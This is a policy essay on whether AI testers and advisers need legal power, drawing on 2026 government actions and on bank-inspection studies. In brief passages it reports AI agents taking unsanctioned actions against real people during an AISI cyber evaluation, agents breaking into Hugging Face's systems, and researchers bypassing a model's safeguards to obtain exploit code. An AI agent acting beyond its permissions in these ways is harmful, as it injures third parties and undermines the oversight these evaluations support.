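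Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The incident weakens any assumption that government testers handle dangerous models more safely than developers do.

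Finally, people may mistake a good result for proof that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the science too young to provide such proof, but a developer can still advertise that a government examined its model before launch. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for public, standardised tests whose results outsiders can interpret. Exaggerated claims would then be easier to expose, although developers could also train their models to do well on the tests. Even an accurate result goes out of date quickly. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled to complete multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

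## The view that neither works without legal power

A tester can show a developer that a safeguard fails but can't make the developer repair it. The company can still launch on schedule and turn the tester away next time. An adviser has even less leverage over the company. People who want legislation conclude that companies change when refusing has consequences, so advice and testing achieve little unless somebody can impose those consequences.

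### When goodwill is enough

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it. Outside evaluators can examine a system, warn about it and perhaps publish their findings, but the developer still decides what to do. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee applies the point to AISI. It argues that while companies cooperate only by choice, officials can't be sure of seeing a new model before its launch or of hearing about incidents, and they have no assurance that a company will act if it disagrees with them about a model's safety.

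Disagreement is the hardest of these problems. A company that accepts a tester's finding and can fix the flaw cheaply doesn't need an order. Legal power matters when the company thinks the tester is wrong, or agrees but doesn't want to delay the launch. The claim that nothing works without legal power is therefore too strong if taken literally, since METR had no powers when it found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. The real dispute is over how often a developer's interests diverge from the public's. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest measuring this by counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use a power to stop them. If developers published that number, outsiders could see how much goodwill achieves.

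Defenders of voluntary testing think that goodwill gives testers deeper access than compulsion would, and helps companies fix flaws faster. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already received the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Anthropic, in an account of its work with CAISI and AISI, describes giving government testers direct access to the scores that its filters assign to messages, so that they could see how close each attack came to succeeding and refine the next one. At critical times the two sides spoke daily. Anthropic thinks that long collaboration like this uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation does. A company under compulsion might have its lawyers hand over only what the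 statute lists. Its engineers might also hesitate to show an unfinished filter to someone who could block the launch because of its faults.

This is plausible, but it compares actual cooperation with a hypothetical law. Bank supervisors have legal power and still get daily reports and frequent meetings, and Parliament could require access to filter scores as easily as access to models. The voluntary system also makes it hard to know who is cooperating. In January 2026, an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. The government wouldn't say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The three companies in eWEEK's account of Narayan's evidence don't include xAI or Meta. This doesn't mean that either has refused, but a developer that did refuse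 could expect little public embarrassment.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

In June 2026, just after announcing a voluntary system, the US government dealt with one developer by compulsion and another by request. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a framework for the system. Under it, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release, but it left the government's existing powers under other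 laws unchanged.

The government used one of those powers ten days later. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June, the company received an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign staff. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

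Anthropic described these events in a statement the same day, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that this was the first time the government had ordered an AI company to restrict a model.

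The government's reasons are known mostly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some of its competitors', could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests, and CAISI tested the result. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use on 1 July.

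Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

Anthropic thus strengthened a safeguard and accepted continuing obligations within 18 days of an order. This is the best evidence from 2026 for the effect of legal power, but the order wasn't the only cause. Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing, and CAISI checked the repair. Anthropic had also let the US government, AISI and others attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and it might well have blocked the bypass without an order, perhaps more slowly and with fewer false alarms. The order clearly caused the shutdown, but it is much less certain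 how much it contributed to the new filter.

A company's compliance also doesn't prove that the public became safer. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the government took two products away from their users for two weeks or more to fix a minor problem. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the flaw, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers seem to have been less alarmed than the officials who issued the order.

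Export controls were a crude tool for the purpose because they depend on who is using a model and don't set a standard for its safeguards. Anthropic didn't object to legal power as such, and it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law by Congress and based on technical evidence.

The government treated OpenAI more gently. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed the next day, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government approved around 20 companies,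 but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

CAISI then did further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public launch would follow two days later. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June order bars compulsory clearance. The order's wording is narrower and only rules out reading one of its sections as authority for such a requirement.

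OpenAI's consent is weak evidence of goodwill because the request came within two weeks of the government forcing a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI had a recent example of what officials could do to a company that displeased them. It said it agreed because this seemed the best route to a wide release, but that it didn't want such a process to become the default because delay keeps good tools from users and cyber defenders. The request changed when OpenAI released the model and who got it first, but Axios doesn't mention any safeguard that OpenAI changed because of CAISI's extra tests.

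During these weeks the government may also have weakened publicity, one of the alternatives to legal power. The Center for AI Safety relays reports that, days after the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Publishing a bad result can put pressure on a developer without any new law. If customers can't read the result, the tester depends more on officials who are willing to act on it. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

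### Washington and AISI's access

When AISI ran into difficulties in September, the US government could influence developers but the British government couldn't compel them. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported from unnamed sources that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), a senior US official defended the practice to Politico by saying "they're American companies", and called it the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, gives a more practical reason, that Washington wanted to secure American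 systems before sharing the models with partners.

Neither company had confirmed the request to Kelly by the time of publication, but the official's defence comes close to confirmation. The evidence for the reversal is weaker. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the real interruption may have been shorter or longer.

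Supporters of legislation can fairly point out that AISI had no legal right to invoke. But the companies were apparently doing what their own government asked, so a lack of goodwill wasn't necessarily the problem. Their goodwill may have been weakening anyway, since Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A British law would have put OpenAI and Anthropic under conflicting demands from two governments, and they might have obeyed the US government and delayed their launches in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recognises that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the US or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but that would influence a developer only as much as it valued British customers.

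### The British debate over a legal duty

Narayan defended voluntary testing in his July evidence but accepted that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach. Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

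Ten days later, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) is mainly about harms to people whom AI systems already affect. The full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and workers disciplined without good cause. The committee wants developers, who can now pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, to take more of the responsibility. Parliament could pass a bill that met many of these concerns without requiring anyone to test a frontier model before release. Replying to a different committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) made no commitment and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

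The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier models. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four developers, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its November report identifies ten gaps in British law and practice. Powers of access, independent checks on safety claims and compulsory incident reporting would make outsiders more likely to learn of a flaw. A power to halt a release and clearer liability for harm would make the consequences for the developer more serious once someone found the flaw.

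Parliament would need to give AISI a right of access and ministers a power to stop releases. With a right of access alone, AISI could no longer be shut out, but developers could still ignore its findings. If ministers could only stop releases, they would depend on what the companies chose to tell them. The EU AI Office already has both kinds of power, which back a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they are meeting binding duties.

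AISI isn't a regulator, and developers deal with it on that understanding. If its findings could lead straight to a ban, Anthropic's engineers might share less with its testers. Giving another body the power to impose a ban would help a little, though developers would know that AISI's results could reach that body. Some loss of candour is probably worth accepting to gain access to companies that now offer none, unless the only models that matter belong to companies that already cooperate.

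Parliament would also have to define what developers must submit. eWEEK points out that a duty could cover the base model alone, or an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. In AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July 2026, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber filters switched off, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A test of the model in a closed chat window would have been unlikely to reveal this behaviour. But customers can connect agents to so many tools that no law could sensibly require a test of every combination.

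### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None had become law by then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but by different means.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The main effect would be that an unresolved flaw could stop the developer from selling the model at all. This would also give the developer a reason to look for flaws before the regulator does. Requiring approval at release would do less about models running inside a company, as in the Hugging Face incident.

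The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be much better placed to notice internal problems. Unlike the evaluators that Anthropic has promised to host, they would work for the state. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so problems would be both more likely to be discovered and more expensive for developers. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and in 2026 the government restricted, tested and released several generations of models in far less time.

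Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its licensed assessors would make problems more likely to be discovered, but without a federal standard to meet, a developer could dispute what counts as a problem until the government was ready to block the model.

All these powers would depend on whether officials were willing to use them. Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank both failed in 2023 even though their supervisors had plenty of legal power.

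### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Several developers and officials prefer a middle ground between a government regulator and voluntary cooperation, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how quickly the idea spread to AI. Thomas proposed a version in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for one in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC.

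Thomas thinks the industry's expertise is useful only with legal backing. Developers can write technical rules faster than officials can, but without outside pressure their best strategy would be to write one acceptable set and stop. He would therefore let the supervising agency request a specific rule by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. Companies would rather draft the rule themselves, so the threat of an agency-written rule should often be enough. This would use legal power more modestly than a ban, and it could improve the advice developers get, because the people writing it would know how the systems work.

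The body's staff would also audit each member, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the government agency would keep the power to suspend a model or levy a large fine. Thomas's design would strengthen advice, testing and the consequences of failure together, so if it worked, it would be very hard to tell which of them had been responsible.

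Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. Thomas would give independent members a majority on its board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and fund it through a charge on computing providers so that no developer could threaten its budget. That funding would let it pay engineers about $1 million a year, his benchmark for hiring them. He also thinks a private board would resist political pressure better than an agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. This addresses only part of Gadinis's objection to White House control, because the supervising agency would still answer to the president and could veto candidates for the board.

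The threshold for membership is a weaker part of the design. Thomas would initially include any developer whose model took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same measure that could have left o1-mini outside California's bill. He accepts that it is imprecise and wants the supervising agency to replace it with a capability test. He argues that existing members shouldn't control the threshold because they could set it to suit themselves.

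Compulsory membership and binding rules would need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that the government could buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards. A developer that didn't need federal contracts could still ignore the standards.

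## Whether inspections change banks more than lighter reviews

Bank supervisors use both on-site inspections and lighter, desk-based targeted reviews. If closer examination changes companies more, the difference should show up in the banks' figures. In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026) looked for this difference by studying both methods as the European Central Bank (ECB) applied them to the same kind of lending at about the same time. Two of the three authors work for the ECB, so they were assessing their own employer, but they could use confidential records that outsiders rarely see.

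### Two campaigns on commercial property

In 2021 the ECB chose bank loans on offices, shops and other commercial property as a supervisory priority, partly because remote work and online shopping were reducing demand for these buildings. Commercial property prices in the EU then fell by about 16% between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2024.

The ECB inspected this lending at 22 large banks in 2021 and 2022. Each inspection took up to three months. The inspectors, who were independent of the bank's usual supervisors, checked how it granted loans, valued the buildings securing them and prepared for losses. They often found valuations out of line with the market. Afterwards the ECB sent each bank's chief executive a letter listing required or recommended actions, with deadlines for some of them.

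The targeted review began in September 2021 with a comparison of figures from 32 banks. Supervisors then chose 15 for a closer off-site review because they had lent heavily against offices or shops, had worrying risk figures or had supplied doubtful data. These 15 banks received feedback in the third quarter of 2022. None was among the 22 inspected banks. Another 44 large banks went through neither exercise and served as the comparison group.

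Jo and colleagues measured the coverage ratios of all 81 banks every quarter from 2020 to 2024. When a borrower stops paying, the bank sets aside money, called a provision, for the loss it expects. The coverage ratio is the bank's provisions for commercial property loans divided by the value of those loans that have gone bad. A bank with €100 million of bad loans and €60 million of provisions has a ratio of 60%, close to the median in the study. A higher ratio means that the bank has already absorbed more of the likely loss, which leaves less that it could hide.

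They used difference-in-differences, comparing each treated group with the 44 other banks.

| | Inspections | Targeted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 22 | 15 |
| Average effect on the coverage ratio, with all controls | +12.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Standard error | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Corrective measures per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Measures of high or very high severity | 60% | 28% |
| Measures about loss provisions | 29 | 2 |

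Across four versions of the calculation, coverage ratios at inspected banks rose by 12.1 to 14.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The simplest version, without controls for the banks' characteristics, gave a similar estimate that wasn't statistically significant. For a bank with the inspected group's average lending (€11.7 billion) and average share of bad loans (6.5%), 12 points would mean about €90 million more in provisions. Much of the relative rise occurred because the comparison banks' average ratio fell after 2022 while the inspected banks' ratio stayed fairly stable.

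The effect of inspections also lasted. Coverage ratios were 9 points higher in the quarter when inspectors arrived, almost 20 points higher six quarters later and about 17 points higher after eight. The estimates shrink from the tenth quarter, but those later estimates rely only on banks that the ECB inspected early in the campaign.

Reviewed banks' ratios were about 9 points higher one quarter after the feedback and 12 points higher after two quarters, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the first year. Averaged over the whole period, the effect was between 0.4 and 3.6 points and never statistically significant.

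The study provides good evidence that inspected banks changed, but much weaker evidence that they changed more than reviewed banks would have if their desk-based supervisors had put in as much effort as an inspection takes. Jo and colleagues don't test the two methods directly against each other. The estimate for inspections falls well within the 95% range for the average effect of reviews, which runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 17. The two estimates in the table differ by 8.6 points, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives that gap a standard error of about 8.4, so it could easily be chance.

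### Differences other than the examination

Supervisors chose banks according to risk, but did so differently for the two exercises. On average, the reviewed banks had two and a half times as much commercial property lending as the inspected banks. The review also left out banks that the ECB had already inspected in 2021. Jo and colleagues control for many such differences, and the groups' ratios moved broadly in parallel before the interventions. Even so, Jo and colleagues call their results "robust conditional associations" and do not claim definite causal effects.

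The study also starts measuring the effects of an inspection when the team arrives, but those of a review only when the bank receives its feedback, a year after the exercise began. If a bank raised its provisions as soon as supervisors started asking difficult questions, the study would have missed some of the review's effect.

The biggest problem with this comparison is that the two groups of banks received different corrective measures afterwards. Inspections produced 297 measures and reviews produced 76. Inspectors issued more than twice as many per bank, and a much larger share were severe. Inspection measures were also more likely to bear directly on the outcome studied, the coverage ratio. Inspected banks received about ten times as many measures per bank on loss provisions as reviewed banks, whereas a third of the review measures concerned governance, strategy and policy. A bank that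 improves its board's oversight of property lending may become safer without its coverage ratio changing.

So an inspected bank's ratio may have risen simply because supervisors told it to make more provisions. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such mechanical adjustments from a real change in the bank's attitude to risk. They attribute the stronger effect of inspections to the binding follow-up and the number, severity and content of the measures, as well as to the intrusive visit itself. In the terms of the argument about AI, the inspected banks received more testing, advice and legal pressure at once.

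The 9-point rise in the first quarter is a partial exception, because it usually came before the ECB had sent its letter. Some banks began correcting weaknesses right after the opening meeting, when the head of the inspection explained what the team would examine. An inspection can therefore change a bank before any formal order. But these banks knew an order was likely to follow, so an evaluator without any powers couldn't count on the same reaction.

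### Inspections that were almost random

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) handles the selection problem much better. It covers the Bank of Italy's inspections of small mutual banks from 2010 to 2017. Each year the central bank excluded the healthier banks and listed an average of about 143 as eligible for inspection, but it had enough inspectors for only about 77. A computer ranked the banks using factors such as location and the time since the last inspection, and the number of staff available in each part of the country determined how many it inspected there.

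Among the inspected banks, a high place in the ranking didn't predict poor financial health. The roughly 66 eligible banks that inspectors didn't reach were similar to the inspected ones on most measures, apart from profitability. The selection was far closer to random than the ECB's, though not fully random, because supervisors added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes because of inside information.

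The banks had no warning. Teams of about five inspectors spent an average of 66 days reading loan files, internal documents and correspondence with borrowers. Relative to uninspected banks, inspected banks increased the stock of loans they classed as bad by about 3.6% and their provisions by 3.8%, almost entirely within the first quarter. Borrowers' finances are unlikely to have suddenly worsened when the inspectors arrived, so the banks had probably been understating their losses.

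Inspected banks' lending fell by 2.3% to 2.5% and recovered after about seven quarters. The banks cut credit by about 66% to firms whose loans they had just reclassified as bad, which accounted for the whole decline, and lent more to healthier firms. This result is more impressive than a higher coverage ratio because the banks changed whom they lent to as well as how they described their loans.

The comparison banks still had to send the Bank of Italy monthly figures, which officials monitored remotely. The study therefore measures what a visit adds to this routine monitoring, and it shows that a visit adds a good deal. The figures sent to remote supervisors had been too optimistic, which could be detected only by reading the files.

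Selecting banks for inspection almost at random doesn't separate the effects of the inspection's different parts. Inspectors could press a bank to reclassify loans, propose fines and, in the worst cases, recommend that the authorities take control of it. Passalacqua and colleagues mostly describe the reclassifications as forced, but in a footnote they call them suggestions that a bank could decline. Such suggestions still carry weight because the inspectors making them can also propose fines.

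Another Italian study comes a little closer to separating the effect of an inspection from the effect of any penalties that follow. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks required to report possible money laundering. The authorities inspected 325 of them in 2012 and 2013, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary steps ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports than comparable uninspected banks. The increase included reports that the financial intelligence unit rated as high risk, so the banks weren't just protecting themselves by reporting everything.

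Gara and colleagues found that inspections followed by disciplinary action drove this increase. But inspectors discipline the banks where they find failings, so the discipline may have caused the change, or it may only have marked the banks with the most to change. A bank that was already reporting properly had nothing to correct, so its reports would have stayed the same whatever powers the inspectors had. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for the view that examination achieves little without legal power. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare banks with equally bad failings, some of which received only the findings while others also faced disciplinary action.

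### The effect stopped where the inspection stopped

The best evidence on how far an inspection's influence spreads comes from Portugal. After the country's international bailout in 2011, supervisors ordered special inspections of its eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of banking assets. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) studies two of these inspections, one in 2012 that concentrated on loans to construction and property firms and one in 2013 that covered business loans in general.

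"Zombie lending" means giving new credit to an insolvent firm. The firm uses the new loan to keep up payments on the old one, so the bank avoids admitting a loss. Bonfim and colleagues counted a firm as a zombie if it owed more than it owned, and they recorded whether its existing banks increased their lending to it each quarter.

The researchers then added a third comparison to difference-in-differences. Many Portuguese firms borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare lending to the same firm by an inspected and an uninspected bank, before and after the inspection. If a failing firm wanted less credit in 2013, it would have wanted less from both. They then checked whether the gap between the banks had changed more for zombies than for healthy firms, which removes any general change in the inspected banks' lending.

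After the 2013 inspection, inspected banks were 3.7 percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm in a given quarter. Banks normally refinanced about 18% of them, so this was a fall of roughly a fifth. The inspected banks were much larger than the others, which could have distorted the comparison. But a comparison of only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones showed a slightly bigger fall, of nearly 5 points.

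There are two plausible reasons for the change. Once inspectors had made the banks admit losses, the banks may have had little reason to lend more to conceal them. Alternatively, the inspection may have frightened the banks into behaving better everywhere to avoid another one. The 2012 inspection made it possible to distinguish between these explanations because it covered only some sectors. Inspected banks became 4.4 percentage points less likely to refinance zombie firms in construction and property. In hotels and restaurants, which the inspection did not cover, the estimated change was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant.

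The second estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a modest spillover could have gone unnoticed. It also comes from only one pair of related industries. Still, if fear of inspectors had been the main cause, the banks should have cut zombie lending in hotels and restaurants by a similar amount, and they didn't.

The Italian results fit this pattern. When an inspected bank reclassified a firm's loan as bad, uninspected banks that also lent to the firm kept treating its loans as sound in 98% of cases during the following year. Passalacqua and colleagues do report broader changes inside inspected banks, where directors became more likely to leave and management hired more staff for supervision and control. But these inspections covered the whole bank, including how it was run, so the changes were still within the area inspectors had examined. Studies of other kinds of supervision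 do report more general discipline, including studies of EU stress tests and *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025), which examines monitoring in Brazil.

How far an inspection's effects spread may depend more on the consequences for banks than on which files the auditors read. In the 2012 inspection, auditors looked at loans to 2,856 firms, which made up 56% by value of the loans they could have examined. They used this sample to estimate losses on the rest, and the banks had to recognise another €861 million in losses. Nobody told the banks to stop lending to any particular firm, but lending changed across construction and property as a whole, about the same range of lending that the estimated losses covered. This included lending to firms whose files the auditors may never have opened.

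The banks also seem to have learned from the first inspection. In 2012 they hardly changed their lending until the final report arrived, but in 2013 they began cutting it as soon as the inspection started, presumably because they expected a similar result. The start of an inspection can therefore be enough to change how a company behaves, once the company has seen an earlier one prove expensive.

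### What carries over to AI developers

AI testers should expect most of the improvement to come in the areas they test. This fits the uneven progress that AISI found in safeguards, though outside testing may not have caused it. If the Portuguese pattern holds, a developer that has just repaired its biological safeguards after a government test won't necessarily check its defences against fraud. The testers would have to test those defences too, or give their findings consequences beyond the specific flaw. For example, they could estimate from a sample of successful attacks how often a whole class of safeguards fails, and expect the developer to fix the whole class, which is roughly what the Portuguese auditors did with loans.

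Inspecting only some firms can also move problems to the others. After the 2012 inspection, uninspected Portuguese banks may have taken on some of the failing firms that inspected banks had dropped. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack could similarly switch to a developer that nobody tests. Testing only the developers that volunteer would then reduce the overall risk by less than the improvement in their own models suggests.

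The banks' reason for changing is harder to apply to AI developers. Once an inspection leads a bank to admit that a loan is bad, the bank has to make a provision for it. This reduces its profits and capital, and it no longer has an incentive to hide the loss. A report that a model's filters fail has no such automatic effect on the developer's finances. The nearest equivalent would be a rule, set in advance, that a failed safeguard test delays the launch or restricts who can use the model.

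However, bank inspections mostly deal with problems that banks are hiding. The Italian banks had reason to understate their losses, and Bonfim and colleagues think the Portuguese banks knew they were overrating their loans. Telling such a bank that its loans are bad gives it little new information, so it makes sense that much of the effect came from pressure. AI developers are more often unaware of their flaws, so a tester without legal power could achieve more than an equally powerless bank inspector. The banking evidence applies much more directly when a developer already knows about a weakness and has decided to accept it.

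The lasting effect of bank inspections is encouraging, but it may not transfer to AI developers either. Over eight quarters, a developer may replace the tested model several times, and a repaired filter can stop working on the next model. Changes are more likely to last if they are made to things that developers keep from one model to the next, such as the software that monitors their internal agents or the rules on who can approve a release.

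AI researchers also lack a measure as good as the coverage ratio. The closest is the number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard, but this varies by expert, and developers don't publish it every quarter in a standard form.

The main argument for keeping lighter reviews is that inspections take so much staff time. The Portuguese inspections took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours. That is about 90 years of full-time work, or most of a year for all of AISI's technical staff. According to a paper summarised by the ECB (2025), which draws on 60 assessments of banking supervision, on-site inspections are the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies. The problems include limited resources and infrequent visits to smaller banks.

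A government institute could use desk-based reviews as the ECB used its comparison of 32 banks, to find which companies and topics deserve a closer look. It could ask every developer the same questions, for example about how it monitors its internal agents, and send testers where the answers were weakest. But reviewers depend on what companies tell them, and the Italian banks' monthly figures looked better than their loan files. So the institute would also need to test some developers whose answers were reassuring.

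## When supervisors' words change banks, and when banks ignore them

Studies of inspections can't show what supervisors achieve just by raising a concern. To find that out, researchers need cases in which officials contacted a bank without fining it, demanding more capital or telling the public, and Brazil's central bank has supplied more than 200 of them.

### Confidential contacts in Brazil

Since the end of 2010, the Central Bank of Brazil has run software that checks the reports lenders have to file. It compares each lender with its own past and with similar lenders, and looks for inconsistent figures. It might issue an alert if a bank's capital buffer shrinks quickly, even if it is still above the legal minimum, or if the deposits at the bank's branches don't add up to the total it reported. Analysts pass the concern to supervisors, who raise it with the bank through anything from an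 email to an on-site visit. Half of these matters are settled within 25 days.

Degryse and colleagues studied 1,285 banks and other lenders in Brazil. Supervisors contacted 204 of them at least once between 2010 and 2022. The researchers used difference-in-differences and followed each contacted bank for two years. Relative to the others, contacted banks reported about 20% more bad loans and set aside about 20% more for losses. Their capital and total lending didn't change significantly, and their profits fell slightly at most.

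The banks also became more careful in lending to borrowers who were behind on their payments, cutting their credit by 3% to 5%, charging them roughly a tenth more interest and giving them shorter loans. The credit cuts were much smaller than those that followed the Italian and Portuguese inspections. The effect on reported bad loans and provisions faded and was no longer statistically significant after 15 to 18 months.

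Very few of the contacts in Brazil concerned lending, and the results hold without those few. A bank asked about something else started reporting its loans more honestly, although no official had pointed to a particular loan. In Portugal, by contrast, lending hardly changed outside the sectors that inspectors examined.

An alert may indicate that a bank is already in trouble, so its bad loans might have risen anyway. The contacted banks were larger, less profitable and more thinly capitalised than the others. But the two groups had moved in parallel during the nine months before the contact, and a comparison with closely matched banks gave similar results. The contacted banks also downgraded their riskiest borrowers, which brought their ratings closer to those other banks were already giving the same firms, so their earlier ratings had probably been too generous.

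### Persuasion or the fear of being watched

Degryse and colleagues attribute these changes to moral suasion, but use the term for two different effects. Contact with its supervisors may teach a bank what they want, which is how advice is supposed to work. It may also show the bank how much they can see, which makes it expect them to discover other problems. Their evidence supports the second explanation at least as well as the first.

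The effect came mainly from contacts handled by experienced supervisors. Degryse and colleagues reason that experienced staff are better at explaining a concern, which is consistent with the contacts working as advice. But they concede that such staff are probably also better at enforcement.

The effect also came mainly from contacts about possible breaches of regulations, which made up 60% of the total, and much less from contacts about inconsistent figures. Degryse and colleagues think banks learn more about a supervisor's views from contacts about possible breaches. But a bank that may have broken a rule also has more reason to fear a penalty, so this result makes the study weaker evidence that words alone change what banks do.

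Banks in cities without a regional office of the central bank reacted more strongly than banks in cities with one. They may have assumed that supervisors were too far away to notice what they did, until the contact showed otherwise. This is evidence that the banks feared being caught, since an email explains a supervisor's views equally well at any distance.

Finally, after supervisors contacted one bank, other banks in the same municipality that they hadn't contacted reported about 12% more bad loans and made 10% more provisions. The contacts were confidential, so the news would have had to spread informally. Degryse and colleagues suggest that the neighbours concluded the supervisor was "on to them". But a local downturn could produce the same pattern by setting off an alert at one bank and raising bad loans at all the others too. The calculation allows for national trends but not local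 ones, so the spillover is the least secure of these findings.

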